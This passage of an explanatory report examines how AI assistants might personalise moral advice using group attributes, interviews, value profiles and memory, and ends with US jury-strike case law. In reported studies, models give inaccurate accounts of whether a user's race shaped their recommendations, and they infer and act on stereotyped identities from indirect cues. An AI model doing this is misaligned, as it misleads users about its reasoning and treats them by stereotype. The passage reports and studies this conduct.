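The predictions use the text of the comment, the annotator's group attributes and the annotator's own record of at least 20 ratings. To separate the last two, Gordon and colleagues also trained a version that knew the attributes but not who the annotator was:

| Information used, besides the comment | Average error per annotator |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Group attributes | 0.81 |
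| Group attributes and the annotator's own record | 0.61 |

Group attributes reduced the error by 0.09 points, and adding the annotator's record reduced it by another 0.20. The full version also nearly closed the gap between groups, with errors of 0.60 for white annotators and 0.65 for Black annotators. No version used the record alone, so we can't tell how much the attributes added beyond it. They may have added little, since Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same data in which correcting for how harshly each annotator rates made predictions for individuals far more accurate.

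Predictions were more accurate for whole juries than for single jurors. For groups of ten annotators, the average error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for a conventional classifier. If the errors for individual jurors had been independent, averaging ten of them would have reduced the single-juror error of 0.61 to about 0.19, so some of the error was shared across jurors.

In a further test, 16 moderators of online communities composed juries for a fictional platform. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original data implied. These juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. Accuracy figures can't settle whether those decisions were better, because that depends on who ought to decide what counts as toxic.

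Here the system uses the group attribute to choose jurors, not to guess a user's values, and it predicts each juror's vote mostly from that juror's own ratings. An assistant can use group data in a similar way when it sets out the range of reasonable views on a question. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a population, and 60% of its members hold a view that nobody else shares. Only 3% of the whole population holds it, so an assistant that looks at overall figures might leave it out. Figures for each group would show that most of this group holds the view, and the assistant could then include it in its reply to everyone.

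## How much better is a prediction built on what the person has said?

Knowing a user's group lets a system make a weak first guess about the user's values, and even one noisy answer from the user should improve that guess considerably. Researchers have tested this with real people, using evidence ranging from a short self-description to a two-hour life story.

The most thorough test is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised in late 2026). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

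The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different kinds of information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The last two columns compare each method with the 79.5% rate at which people repeated their own answers.

| Information about the person | Correct answers | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and people's own consistency |
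|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Group attributes | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Predictions from group attributes were about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer, while predictions from the interview were about ten points more accurate. The attributes themselves were probably the main reason for the small gain. When the researchers trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached 75.2% accuracy with interviews and surveys but only 62.2% with group attributes.

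### Dividing by consistency

An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%, which Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, still cite. That figure is the share of correct answers divided by people's own consistency. For the interviews, the revised version gives

69.4% ÷ 79.5% = 87%

Like any score of this kind, it includes the accuracy that comes from simply giving popular answers. Here, giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%, so most of the 87% requires no interview. A more informative figure starts from the most common answer:

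(69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 50%

By this measure, the interview closes half of the gap, and the interview and survey together close two-thirds. Predictions that use both are still wrong on more than a quarter of the questions.

The researchers preregistered the comparison between interviews and group attributes, but not the versions that used survey answers. Three of them later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

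### What the interviews did not improve

Accuracy also varied between groups. With group attributes alone, the gap between the political groups that the model predicted best and worst was 7.9 percentage points. With interviews and surveys, the gap fell to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. However, the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9, and with interviews alone the gap by race doubled from 1.8 points to 3.6.

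Interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions in the economic games, in which people decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with group attributes and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.28 from guessing the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

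The survey predictions may have benefited from the similarity between the questions and the evidence. Attitudes in one part of a survey are a good guide to attitudes in another, and interviewees sometimes answered a survey question while talking about something else. Park and colleagues estimate that interviewees stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. In the Columbia study, where the new questions were less like the old ones, hundreds of earlier answers improved the twins' predictions much less.

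### Predicting answers on other subjects

Ku and colleagues tested how well answers on some subjects predict answers on others. All the answers came from one survey, the 2024 Taiwan Election and Democratization Study, even though the method is called "cross-survey transfer". Three language models received each person's background and answers to 28 questions, and predicted that person's answers to 14 others. The models also saw how common each answer was overall.

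| Method | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression on background facts | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5) | 52.1% |
| Random forest on background facts and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

Background facts again added almost nothing. People's other answers added more than 11 percentage points in the random forest and about half that in the best language model. Unlike the language models, the random forest was trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions.

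The language models and the random forest both got about two-thirds of answers right when predicting which party people thought would best improve welfare. The models did much worse at predicting people's views on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, getting only 23% right compared with the random forest's 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on this subject. But hedging would normally make the models' answers less varied than real people's, and two of the three models gave more varied answers.

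Jia and colleagues found smaller gains in their Dutch panel, where the evidence came from surveys in earlier years. Their best model predicted 51.5% of answers correctly from background facts. A written summary of the person's earlier answers raised this to 52.8%, and adding the most relevant answers themselves raised it to 53.6%. Predictions were more reliable for questions with few options and for people whose answers followed a common pattern. Jia and colleagues recommend the most caution when predicting individuals.

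Jiang and colleagues built a larger test, IndieValueCatalog, from the World Values Survey. They turned its questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death", and recorded which ones each respondent had chosen. A model sees up to 200 of a person's statements and then picks the person's choice on 39 other questions. These are the results for the simpler version of the test, in which similar answers count as one:

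| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, group attributes | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| Most common choice for everyone | 65.0% |
| Small model trained on group attributes | 67.4% |
| Small model trained on people's statements | 73.5% |
| Majority choice of the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

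Given 200 statements about a person, GPT-4o did worse than if it had always picked the popular choice. The statements were informative, since a much smaller model learned to use them well. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models seem to need less special training. In the study by Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 had no special training and did about as well as a statistical model trained on other participants' answers.

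The two small models give the fairest comparison between the kinds of evidence. Predictions from group attributes improved on the popular choice by 2.4 percentage points, and those from people's own statements improved on it by 8.5. The best version of the small model, trained on more data, reached 74.7%.

### Short written profiles of a person's values

Two hundred statements are hard for a user to check. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a short description of what the person seems to care about. One language model, the encoder, writes this profile from some of the person's past ratings. Another, the decoder, uses only the profile to predict how the person will rate something new. The researchers trained the decoder on other people's ratings.

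They measured how much information about the person each kind of evidence gives the decoder. For one rating, this is

information = log(probability given to the real answer with the evidence ÷ probability without it)

averaged over many ratings. Suppose the decoder gives a person's real answer a probability of 0.50 when it knows nothing about them, 0.65 when it sees their past ratings, and 0.60 when it sees the profile. The profile has then kept log(1.2) ÷ log(1.3), or about 70%, of the information in the ratings.

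In the four largest of six datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, the best profiles kept more than 70%. Group attributes generally gave a small gain that could have been due to chance. The exception was political opinions, where the attributes included political affiliation and predicted answers better than the profiles did. Profiles and attributes together generally worked best, so a profile doesn't necessarily capture everything the attributes reveal.

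A profile also lets people see and correct the values the system attributes to them. But a profile that a model infers from ratings is still a guess. Someone who rates a harsh joke as acceptable may value free speech or may not have found the joke harsh. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the model may pick one explanation arbitrarily.

A person's value profile helps more when the system also selects which values to apply. Poole and Jahanbakhsh took value profiles from their 57-item questionnaire and tested whether a small model's advice reflected them. For each request, their method scores 19 values by multiplying each one's importance to the user by its relevance to the request, then tells the model to follow the top two. Another model rated which values the advice expressed. The correlation between the ranking of the user's values and their ranking in the advice was 0.131 with no personalization,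 0.133 with group attributes, 0.292 with the full profile and 0.372 with the selected values.

Additional training raised the correlation to 0.522, although the quality of the reasoning fell somewhat. Human readers rated the chosen values as only slightly more present in advice written to reflect them than in ordinary advice, at 4.62 instead of 4.44 on a six-point scale. The method also worked less well for people who put power or achievement first, perhaps because the model's usual advice tends to favour caring for others.

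### Learning from a few preferences

A system can also learn from a user's choices between answers. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) sets out the task as learning from many people with different goals, then adapting quickly to someone new. A common solution, which *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyses, is to learn most of the model from everybody and fit only a small part to each user. In its simplest form, a reply's score for a user is

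score = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

The features (f₁, f₂ and so on) describe the reply, for example how much it stresses religious duty or freedom from pain. The system learns the features from all its users and gives each user their own weights (w₁, w₂ and so on). If the 68-year-old prefers a reply about pain relief to one about religious duty, the system raises their weight on freedom from pain and lowers their weight on religious duty. Because it estimates only a few weights for each user, it needs far fewer of their choices than it would to train a model from scratch.

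This shortcut depends on earlier users differing in ways that matter to the new one. If nobody in the training data cared about being a burden to their family, the system may have no feature for that concern, and the new user's choices can't express it. The shortcut can also require many examples from the user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) used about 50 to adapt a model to one person's preferences. Few people would want to compare 50 pairs of replies before writing down their wishes for the end of their life.

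### One question to the 68-year-old

Asking one good question may be enough. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops this idea for assistants such as a robot that makes breakfast. A language model proposes questions based on the conversation and the system's current model of the user. The system tries to pick the question that would reveal most about the preferences relevant to the task, and avoids questions the user has already answered.

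A question is useful only if some answer would change what the system does. Suppose the 68-year-old is very religious, and 59% of very religious people object to assisted death. Given only this, the assistant's best guess is that the user objects. Suppose also that half of very religious people go to church every week, and that 65% of that half object, compared with 53% of the other half. Asking whether the user goes every week wouldn't help, because the best guess would be "objects" either way, and the assistant would still be right 59% of the time.

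The assistant could instead ask what worries the user most about such an illness. Suppose half of very religious people would say they are afraid of doing something forbidden, and 90% of that half object to assisted death. The other half would mention pain, machines or their family, and 28% of them object. The assistant would guess that a user in the first half objects and a user in the second half doesn't, and it would be right 81% of the time.

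The answer could also show that the assistant was guessing about the wrong thing. Suppose the user replies that they dread being kept alive by machines for months while their daughter has to decide when to stop. Refusing life support is different from seeking help to die, and a person can object to one and accept the other. The assistant can explain this difference, suggest recording which treatments the user would refuse, and ask whether the daughter knows their wishes. Predicting whether the user objects to assisted death would not have led to this reply. The assistant should still set out the main views on assisted death, since the user asked about it and hasn't said what they think.

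The assistant also has to act on what the person tells it. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, added statements of patients' values to two medical cases, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, and asked four language models for recommendations. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but changed how aggressive their recommended treatment was by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Depending on the model, 62.5% to 100% of the changes were in the expected direction. A model may therefore mention a patient's values without giving them much weight, though two cases are too few for firm conclusions and a small change may sometimes be medically correct.

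### What asking costs

Park and colleagues paid each participant 60 dollars for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. Shorter interviews might work nearly as well. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, so about three-quarters of the gain over predictions from group attributes remained. A real 24-minute interview might do worse, since it would cover fewer subjects than random pieces of a two-hour one.

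Richer evidence is also more sensitive. The interview asked about childhood, family and arrests, and misusing those answers could do far more harm than misusing someone's age and sex. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that a system should use a value profile only with the person's informed consent, which the person must be able to withdraw. They also warn that someone who knows a user's values can write messages designed to persuade that user.

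Being asked about their preferences can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Some of its recommendations broke a stated requirement of the task, such as having the lock installed within a week.

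| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also accepted more recommendations, which was partly reasonable because the recommendations followed the preferences they had just stated. But they accepted more faulty recommendations too, especially when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. Someone who has just told an assistant that they fear machines may therefore be less likely to notice that its draft gets their wishes about machines wrong.

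A system that knows a user's values well can also just repeat them back to the user. The 68-year-old asked whether seeking help to die would be wrong. If the assistant knows that this user puts tradition first, and gives advice that does the same, the user learns only what they already thought. Jiang and colleagues warn that relying on such systems could weaken independent thought. An assistant can reduce this risk by using the person's values to decide which considerations to discuss, while still including the strongest reasons on the other side.

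### Values that people have not settled

People sometimes have no settled preference to report. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Nobody could answer every question directly. When people asked for examples, they could then state a preference 85% of the time, compared with 75% after an explanation. If people need this help when choosing a sweater, many will also need it to state their wishes about a ventilator. The examples an assistant chooses may influence the preference it records, much as jurors' answers changed depending on who asked.

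Preferences can also change after people have stated them. Park and colleagues measured consistency over two weeks, but a person's written wishes for the end of life may have to last for years. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* notes that the earlier reviews that found these preferences stable drew on studies that asked people only twice within a short time. Later studies, which followed people for longer and asked more often, found that the preferences change.

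*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for 24 weeks. The share who considered it important to extend their life changed little, from 43% at the start to 39% at the end, but only 61% of individuals gave a stable answer throughout. On each of the other preferences, including comfort and independence, at least 80% gave stable answers.

These changes matter most when a patient can no longer speak and somebody else has to decide. Relatives usually have far more evidence about the patient than any interview could collect, yet according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), they rarely predict the patient's wishes with more than 68% accuracy. That figure isn't comparable with the survey results because the questions are different. A digital twin might do better than a relative, but none of these studies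 tested one on real end-of-life decisions. It would also need recent evidence, since a twin built from an interview at age 68 could reproduce a wish the person had given up by 75.

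## Do assistants guess a user's group unasked, and does it change their answers?

An assistant may guess the 68-year-old's group from cues such as the mention of a pastor, whereas in demographic prompting somebody states the group. A first name can also suggest sex, ethnicity or religion. Some assistants save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations.

Researchers usually test whether an assistant's answers depend on a user's group by sending the same request many times and changing a single cue, such as the user's name. Chatbots vary their answers at random, so one pair of different answers doesn't show that the cue made the difference. Some researchers also look inside the model for guesses that may not show in its answers.

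### Advice on where to live and study

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each request asked for suitable US universities, or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others stated it outright, or implied it through dialect or a detail such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers then looked up the share of people in each recommended university or neighbourhood who were of the user's race. They also asked the model whether race had influenced its recommendations.

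This table averages the neighbourhood results over the seven models:

| User's race | Share of that race, no cue given | Cue given, model says race had no influence | Cue given, model says race had an influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.7% | 14.4% | 40.4% |
| Hispanic | 30.4% | 35.5% | 47.9% |
| Asian | 11.6% | 13.1% | 20.8% |
| White | 44.7% | 45.4% | too rare to average |

The models usually acknowledged using race when non-White users stated it, but did so at most 7.7% of the time when users only hinted at it. The middle column therefore mostly shows the effect of hints, which was 3.7 percentage points for Black users. Dialect alone changed the recommendations little or not at all, so most of the effect probably came from what users mentioned.

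Some of the denials were true. GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations for Black users were practically the same with no cue (11.17%) as when it denied using race (11.18%). The cues were also probably stronger than those in ordinary conversations, because the researchers compiled them by asking each model what it associated with each race.

A user who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want different suggestions, but the models sometimes offered a very narrow selection. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black population, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half.

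Users who gave no sign of their race got recommendations close to those for White users, so removing every cue did not make the advice neutral. Users of other races had to reveal more about themselves to get advice that took their background into account.

### Reading a guess inside the model

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for guesses in three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. As a model processes a conversation, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads this list. For each group g it calculates

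score(g) = w(g) · h + b(g)

and predicts the group with the highest score. The researchers trained the weights w and b on introductions such as "I am a 16-year-old", and included a "no information" option for introductions that revealed nothing.

They then generated 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. Some conversations mentioned only neutral things, such as bread, while others mentioned things stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup. After six rounds about stereotypically Asian things, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4% of the neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

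These readings are weaker evidence than they look. A conversation about miso soup may leave traces of Asian culture in h without the model treating the user as Asian. The researchers also added the words "I think the race of this user is" before taking a reading, which encourages the model to guess. In neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards classifying users as children, which suggests that the probes can be badly wrong.

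The models' answers help check the probes. When the user asked directly "What is my race?", the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group. Indirect requests revealed assumptions that direct questions alone would have missed. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian things, the user asked for a story about a festival from their culture, and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

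Stating the facts helped, but not always. Even after users had given their gender, Llama's probe assigned them the wrong one up to 38.6% of the time when they discussed topics associated with another gender. Such conversations also made Gemma mention the stereotyped gender more often in its answers to indirect questions, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct such mistakes by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's internal numbers:

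new h = h + N × w(stated group)

This moved all three models towards the group the user had stated. If N was too large, the answer contained only the group's name. The method largely failed when the user had not stated a group. Steering the models towards "no information" made them mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. A developer could therefore use this method to correct a wrong guess once the user has stated their group, but not to stop these models from guessing.

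### Names in ChatGPT

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI took the first messages of about 1.1 million real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the users had different names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

A second model, GPT-4o, compared pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Because such pairs also arise by chance, the researchers subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

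net rate = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

Suppose an assistant can answer an ambiguous request for student projects with ideas about engineering or teaching. If John gets engineering 60% of the time and Mary gets it 40% of the time, the stereotyped pair (engineering for John, teaching for Mary) has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The reversed pair has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The net rate is the difference, 20%. If both get engineering half the time, the net rate is zero.

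In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where the old GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% and the other models stayed below 1%. For GPT-4o mini, the rate was about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's saved memories as when it came from a profile the user wrote. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers, reduced the bias to between a third and a twelfth of its earlier level.

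The results on race are less certain. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's at 0.86 for gender stereotypes but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. OpenAI was also testing its own product on private data, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't check the figures.

The two studies of assistants' answers are compatible, though one found large effects and the other tiny ones. Kantharuban and colleagues chose requests where race could plausibly matter and measured any shift in the recommendations. Eloundou and colleagues counted only harmful stereotypes and averaged over everything people ask, including many requests where a name can hardly make a difference. ChatGPT's low average is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer a question about assisted death.

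### Style, recommendations, facts and moral advice

Differences in style matter less than differences in substance. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to search for patterns such as simpler language for one gender. They used up to 100,000 requests, which let them detect differences of less than one percentage point. But GPT-4o's judgements about which answer was simpler correlated at only 0.48 with people's, so users might not notice many of these differences. Other researchers have reported larger effects. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a study by Yida Chen and others (2024) in which the model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it identified as men than to those it identified as women.

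The evidence is strongest for recommendations, including those for neighbourhoods and universities. Eloundou and colleagues found that ratings for racial stereotypes were generally low, but restaurant suggestions were an exception because ChatGPT might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

They found no significant difference in factual accuracy between names. A name may be too weak a cue. They cite Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as less educated or less proficient in English. The profile stated these attributes, so the model didn't have to guess them.

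The effect on moral advice has been tested least. None of the three experiments set out to vary users' religion or party and compare the moral advice they received. The closest evidence comes from the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, in the reasons models gave for their recommendations. When users stated their race, the models described the areas they suggested to Black users as progressive and those they suggested to White users as moderate. Hispanic and Asian users more often got "traditional" communities. The models were attaching political and cultural values to people who had mentioned only their race. However, these were the words most strongly associated with each group, and the strength of that association doesn't show how often the words appeared.

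An assistant could treat the 68-year-old in the same way without saying anything false, so a test of factual accuracy would not detect it. For example, it might respond to a mention of a pastor with three paragraphs on religious objections to assisted death and one sentence on the arguments for it.

### Memory in current assistants

Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these experiments, and memory has become a standard feature. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 users. They found no user request to save 96% of the memories, but they searched for trigger words such as "remember" and may have missed requests phrased differently. About 7% of the memories contained information, mostly about health, in the categories that European law protects most strictly. OpenAI's policy at the time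 was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked.

Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. Saved memory seems to consist mainly of facts users disclosed, which are better evidence than a guess from a name. But an assistant can still guess someone's values wrongly from an accurate note that they attend church.

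A wrong entry in a model's notes may also last. In a small test in *The Personalization Mirage*, a 2026 study of how models invent user profiles, a model updated its notes on a user after each of eight messages. Its instructions were to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which the study describes as similar to how real memory systems behave. Under such a rule, "religious" would stay in the notes until the user happened to deny it.

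There is some evidence that personal information changes what current assistants produce. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) found that personalization influenced the software ChatGPT helped people create. Its 20 participants had mixed views about this and tended to prefer that ChatGPT remember details about a project rather than about them. The study did not test whether memory changes moral advice.

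In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions, including some answers that drew on an assistant's saved memories of them. They did not consistently prefer the personalized answers, and they rated more aggressive personalization less favourably. Automatic evaluators preferred the personalized answers more often than the users did, so a developer who relied on such evaluators could train an assistant to use personal information more than people want.

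### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. That could encourage guessing, but the new Spec also limits it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency.

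OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on memories and other context, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Under it, a model should not use information merely because it is available, and should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. When asked how it used context, it should answer fully and correctly.

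These rules concern context in general, but they fit the 68-year-old's case well. The user's objection to assisted death is a sensitive inference, so the assistant should state it or ask. The rule about answering questions may be harder to follow. A model's denial that race played a part isn't necessarily deceptive, because the model may have no reliable access to what produced its earlier answer. Comparing answers with and without the cue would test the new rules much better than KIberblick's suggestion, which is to ask the model why it personalized a reply. The study by Kantharuban and colleagues shows why asking is a poor test. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

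Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on specific rules and mostly describes factors and priorities for Claude to weigh in reaching an overall judgement. This lets Claude treat a guess about spelling differently from a guess about religion, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when Claude has broken a rule. Common Sense Media, which assesses technology for families, reports that Claude keeps a background profile of each user that shapes its answers, and that users can edit or delete it at any time, which lets them correct some assumptions.

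The same assessment shows that some guesses are meant to protect the user. It criticises Claude's checks for under-age users because they don't trigger consistently and a new chat can bypass them. An assistant that never guessed age could not adjust its answers for a child who hadn't mentioned being one.

### Should an assistant announce its guesses?

Kantharuban and colleagues argue that models should always be open about taking a user's identity into account. Neplenbroek and colleagues want users to know when a model has inferred their identity and to control whether it affects the answers. The main reason is that people can't correct a guess they don't know about. If the pastor is the user's brother-in-law, the 68-year-old may read a reply full of religious objections and conclude that there is nothing else to say.

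But announcing every guess would be tiresome and sometimes insulting, for example if an assistant told people it assumed they were religious because they live in a rural area. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec says models should work context into their answers silently or naturally where possible. An announcement can also misstate what influenced the answer.

A simple comparison helps to show when disclosure is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, L the harm done by a wrong guess that nobody corrects, and c the cost of mentioning it. If the user would correct a mistake on seeing it, the assistant should mention the guess when

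(1 − p) × L > c

An assistant that uses British spelling because the user wrote "colour" is probably right, and a mistake does little harm, so it doesn't need to announce its guess. A guess that a very religious person objects to assisted death is wrong about 41% of the time, going by Leppert's survey. If a wrong guess does ten times as much harm as announcing the guess, the expected harm of staying silent is 4.1 times the harm of announcing it, so disclosure is clearly better. But announcements also tend to do more harm when a wrong guess would be more harmful, because people are more likely to take offence at guesses about religion or race than at guesses about spelling. The studies described here did not measure how much offence such announcements cause.

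A page where users can see and edit their profile avoids interrupting the conversation, but it only helps people who know about it. In *Biased or Personalized?*, 15 of the 20 participants knew that ChatGPT could carry information from one chat to another, and only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Such a page also lists only what the system has saved, not what the model infers during the conversation. Yida Chen and colleagues designed a dashboard that uses probes to show these inferences and lets users change them. If its probes are as unreliable as some that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained, the dashboard might list a 68-year-old user as a child.

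The assistant can often avoid the problem through its wording. It could write, "If your faith guides you on this, you may want to know what your church teaches," and then set out the other views at similar length. The user can then see which consideration the assistant had in mind without being assigned to a group, and can skip the sentence if they aren't religious.

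## Can it be wrong to use a group attribute that predicts accurately?

Suppose the 68-year-old mentions a pastor but says nothing about their own faith. The assistant correctly guesses that the user is a practising Christian. It then answers the question about assisted death mostly with religious considerations and leaves out most other views. Whether this is wrong depends on why one objects to using group attributes, and people often treat four different objections as one.

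One complaint is that such guesses are often wrong. For example, a guess that a very religious user objects to assisted death would be wrong about 41% of the time. Another complaint is that they are wrong more often for some groups than for others, as simulations are for Black Republicans. Better prediction would address both complaints, as long as it improved for the groups the system now predicts worst.

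The other two complaints would apply even to a perfect predictor. A user may feel disrespected because the assistant inferred their opinion from the kind of person they are. Acting on such inferences can also change users' opinions. Suppose 59 of 100 very religious users object to assisted death, and assistants give all 100 mainly religious arguments. If this persuades four of the other 41, the next survey will find that 63% object. The assumption that very religious users object will then be more accurate only because assistants acted on it.

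Lawyers use a juror's race, sex and age to guess how the juror leans. For decades, American courts have had to decide whether a lawyer may act on such a guess even if it has some statistical support.

### Batson and J.E.B.

In a burglary trial in Kentucky, the prosecutor used peremptory challenges to remove all four Black people from the jury pool, and an all-white jury convicted the Black defendant. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause forbids prosecutors from striking jurors because of their race, or because they assume that Black jurors will favour a Black defendant. The Court reasoned that such strikes harm the defendant and the excluded jurors, and damage public confidence in the courts.

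Under an earlier ruling, defendants in practice had to show that prosecutors had struck Black jurors in case after case. *Batson* let them rely on evidence from their own trial. If the defence points to facts that suggest a strike was based on race, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason for it, and the judge decides whether the strike was discriminatory. Later rulings let either side object and extended the rule to civil trials.

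The Court applied the same principle to sex in *J.E.B. v. Alabama ex rel. T.B.* (1994), a paternity case that Alabama brought against a man on behalf of a child's mother. Only ten of the 33 remaining prospective jurors were men. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the state used nine of its ten strikes against men, while the defendant used all but one of his against women. Both sides were using sex to guess how jurors would decide, and the resulting jury was all women.

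Alabama argued that men might sympathise with the defendant and women with the mother. Blackmun, writing for the majority, found almost no support for this, but added that even some statistical support would not have justified the strikes. He also noted that lawyers can ask prospective jurors about their views, so they need not rely on stereotypes.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1994) agreed with the result in a separate opinion, but thought that sex sometimes predicts jurors' views. She cited studies in which women were somewhat more likely than men to convict in rape cases. The later study by Lilley and colleagues found the same pattern. O'Connor still supported the ban. She had earlier described the rule on race as "a statement about what this Nation stands for, rather than a statement of fact", and she now described the rule on sex the same way. On this view, a court can accept that a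 correlation is real and still refuse to let the government act on it.

O'Connor acknowledged that the ban could leave biased jurors on the jury, because a lawyer may correctly sense that a juror is hostile but have no acceptable way of explaining why. She also wanted the ban to bind only the government. Otherwise, she warned, a battered wife on trial for wounding her husband could not use her strikes to get more women onto the jury.

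Her point about who uses the attribute matters for assistants too. A prosecutor uses a juror's race for the state's benefit, and the juror gets nothing. An assistant is supposed to use a guess about religion for the user's benefit, so the comparison with jury strikes is weaker if the guess helps. But the 68-year-old may never find out which arguments the assistant left out, whereas jurors at least know that somebody has dismissed them.

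The law protects some group attributes much more than others. According to Girvan and colleagues, federal appeals courts have consistently allowed lawyers to strike jurors because of their age. Some have protected religious affiliation, but one let prosecutors remove a juror who seemed devoutly Christian, forgiving and reluctant to judge others. The distinction is between assuming something from a person's religion and responding to beliefs the person has revealed, though the two can be hard to separate, as in that case.

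### Why the rules were hard to enforce

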